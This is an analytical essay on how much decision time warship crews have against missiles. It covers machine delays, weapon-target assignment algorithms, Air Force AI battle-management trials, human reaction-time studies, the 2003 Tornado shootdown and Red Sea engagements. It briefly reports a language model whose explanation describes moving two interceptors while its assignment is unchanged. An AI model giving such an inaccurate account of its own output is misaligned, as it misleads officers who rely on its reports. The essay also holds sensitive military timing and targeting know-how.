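The worked examples have assumed a machine delay of 10 seconds. This delay includes several steps of very different lengths, and faster computers shorten only some of them. *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* (1993) describes the steps for American warships and presents a plan for speeding them up. Its author, Ousborne, was an engineer at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory (APL). Simple arithmetic gives some of the times he leaves out.

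| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming a track with a radar that turns every 4 s | 10 s on average | Calculated earlier (illustrative) |
| Confirming a track with a second look on the same sweep | Under 1 s | Ousborne (design goal) |
| Friend-or-foe query and reply | Under 1 ms of signal travel | Calculated for 27.6 km |
| Telling a climb from a descent | About 20 s | Calculated (illustrative) |
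| Recognising the missile's own radar | Depends on when the missile switches it on | Ousborne gives no time |
| Ranking 100 tracks by danger | Under 1 ms | Estimated |
| Assigning interceptors to ten missiles | Well under 1 s | Estimated |
| Locking on and computing the meeting point | No figure | Ousborne gives no time |
| Readying and launching the interceptor | No figure | Ousborne gives no time |

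The steps without a figure can't take very long in some short-range defences, because the six-second response times that Bode and Watts list for these systems cover the whole sequence in automatic mode.

### Tracking, identifying and launching

Most of the delay in a rotating radar comes from waiting for the antenna to come round again. Ousborne describes an upgrade to two naval radars that removes much of this wait. After a first echo, the radar points an extra beam back at the same spot during the same sweep. He expected this to cut the time needed to form a track from several seconds to less than one.

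Identification is harder to speed up, because some of the evidence takes time to appear. A coded radio query and its reply take a fifth of a millisecond to travel to and from an aircraft 27.6 km away. But the lack of a reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, since a friendly aircraft may have a broken transponder and a civilian one may be unable to decode a military query. The defender then has to rely on how the object flies and what it emits.

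The flight path can take much longer to judge. If the radar's height readings are each off by about 150 m, an angular error of 0.3 degrees at 30 km, the difference between two readings is off by about 210 m. An airliner climbing at 10 m/s needs 21 seconds to gain that much height. Averaging many readings shortens this time. A supersonic sea-skimmer is easier to recognise, since no civilian aircraft flies at 850 m/s a few metres above the water. The identifications that take longest therefore tend to involve slower objects, which also leave the crew more time.

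A missile's radar emissions can identify it quickly, because their frequency and pulse pattern differ between types. However, Ousborne listed stricter control of emissions among the trends in missile design. The defender cannot identify a missile this way if it homes on heat, and has to wait if it keeps its radar off until late in its flight.

After choosing a target, the system must point a fire-control radar at it. Ousborne proposed an infrared sensor that scans the horizon once a second and measures direction to about a milliradian, or 20 m at a distance of 20 km. A radar beam one degree wide covers about 350 m at that distance, so the radar can find the target without searching. The computer then calculates where the missile and interceptor will meet, which takes very little arithmetic.

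A ship may also have too few fire-control channels, the radar links that guide interceptors to their targets. If four missiles arrive at once, and a ship has two channels and each engagement occupies one for 8 seconds (an illustrative figure), the third and fourth missiles must wait 8 seconds. A faster computer does not shorten this wait. APL's planned radar would switch rapidly between targets so that one antenna could guide several interceptors.

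Ousborne asks for interceptors that warm up fast and for short intervals between launches. An interceptor launched vertically must also tip over towards its target, and the planned Evolved Seasparrow missile was to do this quickly by steering its exhaust.

### Why the Navy automated the sequence

Ousborne's plan responded to the US Navy's shift after the Cold War toward preparing for regional conflicts near coasts, where ships would detect missiles late and among dense civilian traffic. He warned that long reaction times would delay the interceptor's launch, so that it would meet the missile close enough for debris to damage the ship.

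Part of the delay came from how the equipment was connected. Many ships had largely independent sensors and weapons, joined by point-to-point links and central computers with little room for growth. The first version of the Ship Self-Defense System put two radars and a radio-warning receiver on a shared network, so that each could support either the short-range missile or the gun. Ousborne called this integration and automation "essential to shorten reaction time". The Navy installed a demonstration version on the USS Whidbey Island in spring 1993. He reports that it performed significantly better against several targets at once, but gives no times.

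The goal for later versions was to halve the reaction time of the most advanced systems then in use. Halving the delay in the sea-skimming example more than doubles the crew's time against the Mach 5 missile. But the goal came from the laboratory helping to design the system, and the article does not report whether the finished ships met it.

Besides linking the sensors to reduce machine delay, Ousborne wanted to reduce the time people spend on judgement. Rules of engagement and identification had become complicated, so he wanted operators to manage the system through doctrine set in advance instead of reacting to each missile live.

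### The weapon-target assignment problem

With several missiles in the air, the system must decide which interceptor goes to which missile. Let $w_j$ be the value of what missile $j$ threatens, and let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that interceptor $i$ destroys it. Set $x_{ij}$ to 1 if interceptor $i$ goes to missile $j$ and to 0 if it doesn't. The problem is then to find

$$\min_x \sum_j w_j \prod_i (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}, \qquad \text{with } \sum_j x_{ij} \le 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

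The product is the probability that every interceptor sent at missile $j$ misses it, and the condition prevents an interceptor from being assigned to two missiles at once. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) uses this form but adds the cost of each interceptor, so that the plan does not use an expensive interceptor for a small gain.

Suppose one missile threatens something worth 10 and another threatens something worth 8. Interceptor A has an 80 percent chance of stopping either missile. Interceptor B has a 70 percent chance of stopping the first but only a 30 percent chance of stopping the second. If the defender uses both interceptors, it can assign them in four ways.

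| Plan | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| A at the first missile, B at the second | 10 × 0.2 + 8 × 0.7 = 7.6 |
| B at the first missile, A at the second | 10 × 0.3 + 8 × 0.2 = 4.6 |
| Both at the first missile | 10 × 0.2 × 0.3 + 8 = 8.6 |
| Both at the second missile | 10 + 8 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 11.1 |

The best plan sends A, the better interceptor, at the second missile, even though it is the less valuable target, because B is nearly useless against it. A simple "greedy" method makes the single most useful assignment first, which sends A at the first missile and leaves only B for the second.

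### Why exact answers are hard and good ones are easy

Ten interceptors and ten missiles allow 10 billion plans, and 20 of each allow about $10^{26}$. A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need over three billion years to check all $10^{26}$.

Assigning interceptors is hard because several can share a missile, so the value of each one depends on where the others go. If every interceptor had to target a different missile, the losses would add up independently. The Hungarian algorithm, a classical method, could then find the best pairing of ten interceptors and ten missiles in roughly a thousand steps, despite the large number of possible plans.

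Two identical missiles are enough to show this. Suppose each threatens something worth 1, and each interceptor has its own probability of missing, the same against both. Let $a$ be the product of the miss probabilities for the interceptors sent at the first missile, and $Q$ the product for all the interceptors. The expected loss is

$$a + \frac{Q}{a},$$

which is smallest when $a = \sqrt{Q}$. The ideal plan therefore splits the interceptors into two groups with equal products. Deciding whether a list of numbers allows such a split is a known NP-hard problem. This means that a method that solved every case quickly would also solve every other problem whose answers a computer can check quickly, and nobody has found such a method.

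By the same formula, setting $a$ 10 percent above the ideal value raises the expected loss by less than half a percent over the minimum, so a good answer is easy to find. If the computer spends hours looking for a perfect split, it gains almost nothing over a roughly even one.

A greedy plan also always saves at least half the value that the best plan would, because each extra interceptor sent at a missile adds less than the one before. In the example above, the greedy plan saves 10.4 of the 18 at stake, compared with 13.4 for the best plan. Andersen, Pavlikov and Toffolo (2022) instead approximated the problem's curves with short straight lines, and found the resulting problems relatively easy to solve even for large cases.

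### Published computing times

*Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* describes algorithms that find almost optimal plans for 200 weapons and 200 targets within a few seconds, and exact solutions for up to 80 of each. In *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, Bertsimas and Paskov (2025) found exact solutions in seconds to problems that had previously taken hours. Their method can handle 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop, a far larger problem than any ship or battery would face.

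A model designed for ships takes about two seconds on an ordinary laptop to assign four weapons to 13 targets. That seems slow for such a small problem, probably because the model also plans shots at targets not yet in range.

A few seconds is also the usual time limit for weapon assignment, according to *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025). Its proposed method, which runs on graphics processors, averaged 10 seconds on standard mathematical test problems, compared with 21 to 415 seconds for five other methods. These times do not directly indicate how long weapon assignment would take.

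In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025) replaced the optimiser with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model. They simulated an attack by ten targets on three protected sites, with ten interceptors to assign. At each step, the program sent the model the distances, speeds and priorities over a network connection and received a list of assignments 1 to 2 seconds later. If the model kept returning unusable lists, a classical algorithm took over. The interceptors stopped all ten targets, but the classical algorithms did about as well.

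The test was easy. The targets flew in two dimensions without manoeuvring, the interceptors were already in the air, and the last intercept came after 290 seconds. The program could also take its first assignment from the Hungarian algorithm, and the model was instructed to keep the previous plan unless a change was clearly better. A model that repeated a good starting plan might therefore have scored well.

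Autenrieb and Ostermann say their approach makes the assignments easier to interpret. But in the sample answer they print, the explanation describes moving two interceptors, while the assignment is identical to the previous one. The sample is only illustrative, but such an explanation could mislead an officer with seconds to decide. For ten interceptors against ten targets, the language model is also far slower than the Hungarian algorithm, which needs only about a thousand steps.

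### Identification and communication as bottlenecks

For a single ship or battery, computing the weapon assignment is very unlikely to be the main delay. Ten incoming missiles are a tiny problem by the standards of these papers, and a greedy method can solve it with about a thousand comparisons. But confirming a track with a slow radar or checking whether an aircraft is climbing can take ten seconds or more.

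Weapon assignment also depends on correct identification. If the system mistakes an airliner for a missile heading toward a carrier, it gives the airliner a high value, and a better assignment algorithm will choose a more effective interceptor to fire at it.

With several units, communication also takes time. Mammadov and colleagues point out that a central computer needs data from every unit, which uses bandwidth and adds delay, and that losing the computer can disable the whole defence. In their alternative, each unit calculates how much its own interceptor would reduce the expected loss and sends that number to its neighbours as a bid. They prove that the gains from non-conflicting bids add up, so the network can accept several at once and needs fewer messages. In their simulations, this method found better assignments with less communication than two other methods.

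Sharing the calculation this way still requires the ships to exchange messages. Suppose four ships can pass messages only along a chain, and each can transmit once every two seconds. A bid from one end may take six seconds to reach the other, during which a missile at 850 m/s covers about 5 km. These numbers are illustrative, but a six-second wait would be far longer than the computing time.

People may also disagree about the information they share. *Why Missile Defence Now Depends On Resilient Sensors And Command Networks* (Thakur, 2026) argues that forces can remain electronically connected but be unable to act, because they do not trust the same data or know who decides between conflicting tracks. It does not estimate how long such disputes last, but a crew that has to telephone another unit to settle one could easily use up an 18-second budget.

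### AI aids for air battle managers

The best-publicised recent trials of AI in this kind of work are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments. Software teams spend about two weeks building tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from control centres, and test the tools in simulated combat. In May 2026, the Air Force ran a larger version called MASH, which linked several tools.

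The figures below come from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026), and DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026).

| Experiment | Task | People without the tools | AI tools | Errors |
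|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose weapons for a target | 3 plans in about 16 min | 10 plans in about 8 s | Similar to people's; one tool 70% valid |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plan a whole operation | About 19 min, 48% valid | Under 1 min | Best tool 97% valid |
| MASH, May 2026 | Identify, choose weapons and plan | 1 task in 50–60 min | 5 or 6 tasks in the same time | Analysis under way |

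In DASH 2, six companies and a military team built tools that ranked the available weapons. Battle managers first worked without the tools, and DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) reports that one task took them about 10 minutes that way. ExecutiveGov describes a DASH experiment in which the same people then ran a similar scenario with the tools. Because they used the tools second, practice could explain some of the improvement.

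Reported speed-ups in DASH 2 range from 16-fold to 400-fold. The larger figure counts plans per second, so it includes plans that nobody needs. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to read the options for one problem, so in practice people depend on the software's ranking.

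Some of the errors were hard to spot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* describes a tool that proposed infrared-guided weapons in weather unsuitable for them. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, told Breaking Defense that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. One change to the algorithm of the tool with 70 percent valid recommendations would have raised that figure above 90 percent, which suggests that its mistakes had a common cause.

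The way DASH 3 compared people with software favoured the software. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) explains that the organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and about 20 pages of new material. The developers of the most accurate tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written instructions into a form the tool could use. The 97 percent figure is also for the best of several tools, while the 48 percent figure covers the people's plans as a whole. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiments, said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

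A later DASH experiment in 2026 changed the rules of engagement during the run, which is closer to real combat. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no speeds or error rates for that experiment.

The U.S. Space Force's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes the MASH tools as "directly translatable" to the Army, Navy and Marine Corps. That may be true for planning. The weapons available in DASH 2 included Army THAAD batteries and Navy destroyers, and a regional commander with many units and several minutes could use such tools to decide which unit should engage a ballistic missile.

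The claim that the DASH 2 tools save time is much weaker for a ship under attack. DASH 2 used an offensive scenario, and the tools replaced work that took people many minutes. Ships automated weapon assignment decades earlier, so they have no ten-minute task to eliminate. A tool that takes 8 seconds would use nearly half of the 18 seconds a crew has against a Mach 2.5 sea-skimming missile.

The error rates would also matter more. If each recommendation has a 97 percent chance of being valid and errors are independent, the chance that all the recommendations against 35 missiles are valid is only about one in three. Planners with several minutes can look for the invalid ones, but a crew with seconds may accept them without checking.

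### What happens to the saved seconds

A faster machine gives people more time to decide only if the system waits for them before firing. If it fires as soon as it is ready, saving five seconds moves the intercept of an 850 m/s missile about 2 km farther from the ship but gives the crew no more time to think.

A navy may also use the time saved by a faster machine for a second shot. Against the 850 m/s missile, halving the machine delay gives the crew 23 seconds to decide instead of 18. If the navy then requires the crew to leave time for shoot-look-shoot, the ship is better protected, but the crew has only 13 seconds to decide, 5 fewer than with the slower machine.

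The MASH participants also used the time they saved mainly to do more tasks, not to think longer about each one. An officer there said the tools let his team finish five or six tasks in the time one had taken. Doing more may be the right choice during a mass attack, because missiles the team has no time to consider can still hit.

Ousborne suggests that on detecting a targeting radar, a ship can launch decoys at once and hold back its interceptors until the attacker fires a missile. He calls firing an interceptor "essentially irrevocable", while decoys need not escalate a confrontation. Automating the decoys would let the ship respond early without rushing the decision to shoot. By contrast, the sample doctrine form in Prengaman and colleagues' paper requires human approval for decoys but lets the system fire missiles on its own.

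## Experiments on how long a human decision takes

The decision budgets calculated so far range from 3 seconds against a Mach 5 sea-skimmer to more than five minutes against a glider that a powerful radar detects at the horizon. Whether a budget is long enough depends on what the person has to do. Reacting to a signal or choosing among a few known responses takes about a second. Noticing that a computer's recommendation is wrong takes several seconds, and understanding a situation well enough to judge it can take 20 seconds or more. Most of the measured times come from drivers and students rather than missile crews.

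### Reacting and choosing

Researchers often time reactions in driving simulators, where an automated car suddenly hands control back to a driver who has been doing something else. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) summarises one such experiment, in which drivers on average looked up after 0.5 seconds, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds and checked their mirrors after about 3 seconds. An officer already watching the right screen has a head start on these drivers. But these times measure only how fast people turn to a task, and a driver with both hands on the wheel may still not know what is happening on the road.

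When every signal has a known correct response, the time needed to choose follows the Hick-Hyman law, which psychologists established in the early 1950s. The average response time is

$$T = a + bH,$$

where $a$ is the time needed to see the signal and move a hand, $H$ is the uncertainty in bits, and $b$ is the extra time per bit. For $n$ equally likely signals, $H = \log_2 n$, so doubling the number of signals adds one bit. Early experiments found that people process about five bits a second, which makes $b$ about 0.2 seconds. *The roles of stimulus and response uncertainty in forced-choice performance* (2016) confirmed the law with a new set of stimuli.

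Suppose that $a$ is also 0.2 seconds (an illustrative value). An officer who has to choose between firing and holding fire then needs

$$T = 0.2 + 0.2\log_2 2 = 0.4 \text{ s}.$$

With eight possible responses, such as different weapons and decoys, the time rises to 0.8 seconds. That is short enough even when only 3 seconds are available, and practice shortens it.

People can respond faster if they accept more errors. If the officer spends 0.1 seconds instead of 0.2 choosing between two options, they process only half a bit at the same five bits a second, and about 11 percent of their answers will be wrong.

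The law also predicts very fast responses when one answer is nearly always right. If the right answer to 99 of every 100 recommendations is yes, the uncertainty is 0.08 bits and adds less than 0.02 seconds to the average response. A quick approval may therefore show only that the officer expected to approve. The law covers tasks in which the signal determines the right response, but in missile defence the hard part is often working out what the signal means.

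### Noticing that a recommendation is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and disregard evidence against it. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021) identifies long quiet periods, monotony, fatigue and boredom as contributing factors. It recommends keeping people engaged by making them actively approve each action, except when there is almost no time, an exception that would cover the fastest missiles.

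Time pressure makes the bias worse. Research cited by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), including a 2004 conference paper by M. L. Cummings, found that operators check recommendations less when they have less time to decide.

Driving experiments give some idea of how long people need to find a problem that nobody has pointed out. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* compared people who had driven throughout with people who took over from an automated car 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard. Lu and colleagues report that those who took over needed at least 8 seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as those who had driven throughout. In another simulator experiment, drivers who had been playing a game on a tablet looked at 29 percent of the hidden hazards when they had 4 seconds to take over,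 and at 47 percent when they had 6.

All these drivers received a signal that the car needed their help. A wrong recommendation to fire usually comes with no such signal, so an officer may need longer than 8 seconds, or may never notice the mistake.

*Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) studied a task closer to air defence, telling friends from enemies before shooting. In each of two experiments, 24 volunteers from a Canadian defence laboratory and local universities played an infantry soldier at a checkpoint. Simulated soldiers appeared one at a time, and the volunteers had to shoot only the enemies, whom they could recognise by weapon, uniform, walk and whether they were aiming a rifle.

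In the first experiment, the volunteers shot more of the enemies and fewer of the friends when they had either a rifle-mounted device that identified friends or a hand-held map of friendly positions. In the second experiment, the map sometimes showed where friends had been ten seconds earlier. The volunteers still shot over 90 percent of the enemies, but they shot significantly more friends than with an up-to-date map. Telling them about the delay made no significant difference.

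The volunteers therefore kept relying on the map even when they knew it was out of date. The experiment does not show how long their decisions took, because Bryant and Smith could not tell when a volunteer had first noticed a figure and so did not analyse response times.

Deferring to a machine is sometimes the right choice. Suppose, for illustration, that a system's recommendations are right 99 percent of the time, a person with a few seconds to look is right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 recommendations, a person who overrules the system whenever they disagree will correct 9 of the system's 10 errors but also reverse 99 of its 990 correct answers. Overruling the system this way makes sense only if the person has information the system lacks, or if a wrong shot is far worse than a missed one.

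### Understanding the situation

Psychologists use the term "situation awareness" for a person's grasp of what is going on. They usually divide it into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next.

The US Navy began studying how its officers make these decisions after the attack on the Stark and the Vincennes's shooting down of an airliner. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris recount that those incidents led the Office of Naval Research to sponsor the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme. Its researchers tested naval officers in tense peacekeeping scenarios near a coast. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues report in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (1996) that existing displays served even experienced officers poorly.

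The TADMUS team designed new displays to support two ways of thinking. In recognition-primed reasoning, an officer matches the situation to a familiar pattern, which is fast. In explanation-based reasoning, the officer builds an account that fits the evidence, which is slower but necessary when no familiar pattern fits. Cowen and Williams describe a later ship-defence display that lists completed, current and upcoming tasks, so that operators spend less effort searching through raw data. Better displays can help officers find information faster, but officers must still wait for information that has not yet arrived.

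Lu and colleagues' own experiment is more useful for measuring how long understanding takes. They recruited 34 people aged 20 to 31 at an engineering university and showed them animated clips of motorway traffic. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and showed four or six cars around the viewer's own. After each clip, participants placed the cars on a map and indicated whether each was slower than, as fast as or faster than their own.

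The participants were quickest to learn which lanes the cars were in, with no significant improvement after 3 seconds. Their count of the cars levelled off at about 7 seconds and their placement of them at about 12. Their judgements of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

People take longer to judge speeds because they have to see something change. In the clips, a car going 1.25 m/s faster than the viewer's gained less than 4 m in 3 seconds but 25 m in 20 seconds. For the same reason, the radar in the earlier example took about 20 seconds to show whether an airliner was climbing, and an officer could not get this evidence sooner by thinking faster.

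### The five-second proposal

In April 2026, ARI proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and time-critical defences, such as those against incoming missiles, would be exempt. The proposal is still relevant to missile defence because ARI was trying to establish the least time a person needs to decide.

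ARI argues that people need at least about 3 seconds to build even minimal situation awareness, and that extra time adds less understanding after about 7 seconds. Five seconds is the midpoint of that range. The main source for both limits is a study by Lu and colleagues, but its results mostly do not support this reading.

The next table shows how much participants improved with longer clips. Each number is an effect size, the average improvement divided by its spread across participants. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A negative number means participants did slightly worse with the longer clip.

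| What participants reproduced | 1 to 3 s | 3 to 7 s | 7 to 12 s | 12 to 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cars | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.59 | −0.07 |
| Positions | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.58 | −0.19 |
| Shape of the layout | −0.01 | 0.56 | 0.20 | −0.15 |
| Relative speeds | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.78 |

Of the four measures, only the shape of the layout fits ARI's account, improving clearly between 3 and 7 seconds and little afterwards. The other three improved more between 7 and 12 seconds than between 3 and 7. Lu and colleagues base their claim that the count of cars levelled off at 7 seconds on the lack of a statistically significant difference between the 7-second and 20-second clips, but that difference was still a medium-sized effect of 0.54. The study had so few participants that the exact pattern is uncertain, but it gives little reason to think that understanding in general levels off at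 7 seconds.

The evidence for a 3-second floor is also weak. Besides the result for lanes, the figure appears in a pilot study in which seven people pressed a key when they felt they could safely take over. The shortest time was 3 seconds, and 12 seconds was generally enough. No clip in the main experiment lasted five seconds, so the experiment did not test the proposed minimum directly. Lu and colleagues also conclude they cannot recommend one lead time for all situations, because the time people need depends strongly on how complex the traffic is.

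The volunteers in Bryant and Smith's experiment used a map that was ten seconds out of date. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* treats that delay as evidence that waiting ten seconds to decide does real harm, and uses it to set an upper limit on decision time. But the volunteers did not wait ten seconds to decide, so the result shows the harm of old data and sets no limit on how long a person should think.

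Other driving studies provide better support for five seconds. Lu and colleagues cite an experiment in which few drivers handled a hazard safely with 2 seconds' warning, but those given 5 or 8 seconds behaved much more safely. Lu, Happee and de Winter write that visually distracted drivers need about 7 seconds to regain situation awareness, which matches ARI's upper figure.

Five seconds is therefore a reasonable minimum for responding to an obvious problem, but probably too short for judging an ambiguous aircraft. ARI says the delay is necessary for meaningful oversight but doesn't guarantee it. It also argues that an operator cannot process and override a recommendation when the whole engagement lasts ten seconds or less. If that is right, five seconds would not be enough either.

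### The shooting of a British Tornado

ARI's main combat example is the loss of a British Tornado on 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war. An American Patriot battery in Kuwait mistook the returning aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar signals, and shot it down, killing both crew members. ARI says the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. It credits this figure to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, a US Army psychologist with over 35 years' experience of air and missile defence systems.

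The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) states instead that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. This figure is probably more reliable, because the report summarises the findings of a board of inquiry that had access to the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries.

Both figures can be right only if the crew fired almost at once, using very little of the minute available, and the interceptor arrived within seconds. The engagement would then have lasted less than ten seconds. The board found that Patriot crews learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, which makes firing that fast plausible.

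The board also found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had delayed firing, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. A delay could have prevented the shooting even if the crew had given the decision no more thought. Haste was probably part of the cause, but the finding doesn't show that the crew had too little time to decide.

Other failures contributed. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered many types from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment had a fault that the aircrew did not know about, and the battery had not loaded one set of codes for querying friendly aircraft. The battery's main communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the battery's crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring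 battery and a limited picture of the airspace.

A five-second minimum would have mattered only if the crew had fired in under five seconds and the aircraft's path had changed enough in the added time. The exemption for incoming missiles might also have applied, since the crew believed it was firing at one.

The second Patriot accident of that war shows another limit of a delay. Hawley writes that after the loss of the Tornado, units put their launchers on standby because commanders wanted a second look before the system fired. Interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired and destroyed a US Navy F-18. Standby had given the director a chance to decide, but he or she either did not know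 or did not remember that the launchers would fire automatically once ready.

### Whether the times apply to missile crews

Training makes people faster at recognising what they have trained for. Lu and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists who saw X-ray images for a quarter of a second found 70 percent of the obvious cancers and 30 percent of the subtle ones. With unlimited time, they found 98 percent of the obvious cancers and 74 percent of the subtle ones.

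A trained crew can probably recognise a typical attack faster than the students recognised a traffic layout, but training helps less when the track is unusual. The Patriot crew's training had focused on generic threats rather than on identifying false alarms. Such training can speed up approval without helping the crew notice a mistake sooner.

A missile defence console can display an object's speed and height as numbers, which should make some judgements faster than in the traffic study, where participants had to estimate them by eye. But a crew may have to reconcile conflicting information and consult other people before anyone decides.

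Lu and colleagues' participants only watched the clips and knew they would have to reproduce them. They were not driving or doing a second task, and the researchers did nothing to make them drowsy. The study may therefore underestimate the time real drivers need. Missile crews also face fear and fatigue. An American general described air-defence duty to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A short laboratory session can hardly recreate such conditions.

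Crews' accounts come from real combat, but people may misjudge how much time they needed. In Lu and colleagues' study, participants who said they had too little time did not make significantly more errors than the others.

### Ranges to set against the budgets

The ranges below are rough estimates. The shorter times are for a trained person facing a clear case, and the longer times are for an ambiguous case. A frightened or exhausted crew may take longer than the upper end of any range.

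| Act | Estimated time | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reacting to a signal | 0.5–1.5 s | Drivers looking up and taking the wheel |
| Choosing among known responses | 0.4–1 s | Hick-Hyman calculation |
| Noticing a wrong recommendation | 3–8 s if the evidence is in view, otherwise longer | Drivers checking mirrors and finding hidden hazards |
| Understanding the situation well enough to judge it | 7–20 s or more | Lu and colleagues' traffic clips |

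The acts partly overlap, so adding all four would count some time twice. An officer who has to turn to the screen, understand the situation and then choose needs roughly 8 to 23 seconds. The 73 seconds available against a subsonic sea-skimmer are ample. The 18 seconds available against a Mach 2.5 missile are enough for a clear case but may be too few for an ambiguous one. Keeping a second shot in reserve cuts those 18 seconds to 8, which is enough to catch an error visible on the screen but seldom enough to understand an unfamiliar situation.

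The Mach 5 missile leaves an officer 3 seconds. That is enough time to react and choose, but an officer who approves the shot that quickly has almost no chance of catching a mistake by the machine. A subsonic missile that the radar detects only at 7.5 km leaves 6 seconds, which is also too little time for the officer to work out the situation from scratch.

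## What the Red Sea engagements show

Most of the reaction times above come from drivers and students, but warship crews in the Red Sea have made this kind of decision under fire. Since late 2023, the Houthis, an Iranian-backed group that controls much of Yemen, have attacked ships there with cruise missiles, ballistic missiles and drones. Some American officers who had to shoot these weapons down have said publicly how long they had.

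In the first engagement, on 19 October 2023, the destroyer USS Carney shot down 15 drones and four land-attack cruise missiles in ten hours, according to the U.S. Navy. The Pentagon later said the attack was headed for Israel (Defense News, *How one warship thwarting a Houthi attack a year ago changed the Navy*, 2024). The Houthis then began attacking ships and fired anti-ship ballistic missiles, which nobody had used in war before. On 26 December, the destroyer USS Laboon and jets from an aircraft carrier shot down three of these missiles (Nieberg, *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*, 2024). By February 2024, four American warships had shot down more than a dozen.

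### The nine-to-20-second statement

When the Carney came home in May 2024, its captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson, told reporters that when a ballistic missile appeared, his crew had to determine whether it was inbound, whether it was within reach of their weapons, and whether anyone was out on deck, where a launch could hurt them. "From start to finish, it's anywhere from nine to 20 seconds," he said. He did not say which events marked the start and finish.

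The 20 seconds he mentioned can't be the missile's whole flight. The flight-time formula for ballistic missiles gives 3.4 minutes for a range of 200 km and 4.1 minutes for 300 km. A missile that flew for only 20 seconds would land about 2 km from its launcher.

He probably didn't mean the warning time either. In February 2024, Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason, told CBS's *60 Minutes* that he could see these missiles "anywhere from one to two minutes out" (Rev, *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*). In the same broadcast, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, deputy commander of US forces in the Middle East, said a destroyer captain has about 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot. Smith gave the same range for his own decision.

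If the missile came from 300 km away, Smith's crew would have seen it only two to three minutes after launch. The horizon does not explain this delay, because an antenna 20 m above the water has a line of sight to a missile at that distance once it has climbed to about 5 km, unless mountains are in the way. The radar may have needed longer to pick the missile out, or Smith may have been thinking of launches from closer range. A missile fired from 100 km away is in the air for less than two and a half minutes.

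The table sets the possible meanings of Robertson's figure against this evidence.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Does 9 to 20 seconds fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile launch | Impact | No, the flight takes minutes |
| First detection | Impact | Unlikely, since Smith had one to two minutes |
| First detection | Intercept | Unlikely, since the interceptor's flight would use most of it |
| First detection | Interceptor launch | Possible, if the machine delay is short |
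| Alert to the crew | Order to fire | Yes, this fits best |

The last reading fits best because Robertson listed questions that a crew has to answer before firing. Stancy's *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment* also presents the figure as the time the sailors had to decide whether and how to counter an attack. Nieberg includes detecting the missile in the same few seconds, which would make the figure the time from detection to launch. The two readings differ by the machine delay, but an outsider cannot calculate that delay by subtracting one from the other.

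Robertson's check for people on deck does not appear in the usual descriptions of an engagement. On 19 October, sailors below heard an announcement to clear the weather decks and, immediately afterwards, missiles leaving the ship. A sailor at the far end of the deck may need longer to get inside than an officer needs to approve the launch. Part of the nine to 20 seconds may therefore be spent waiting for people to get inside, and faster computers or quicker decisions would not shorten that wait.

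It is also unclear whether the officers meant the time they had or the time they took. Cooper said a captain "has" 9 to 15 seconds, which describes the time available for a decision. Robertson seems to have described how long his crew's engagements lasted. A crew that decided in nine seconds may have had another minute available.

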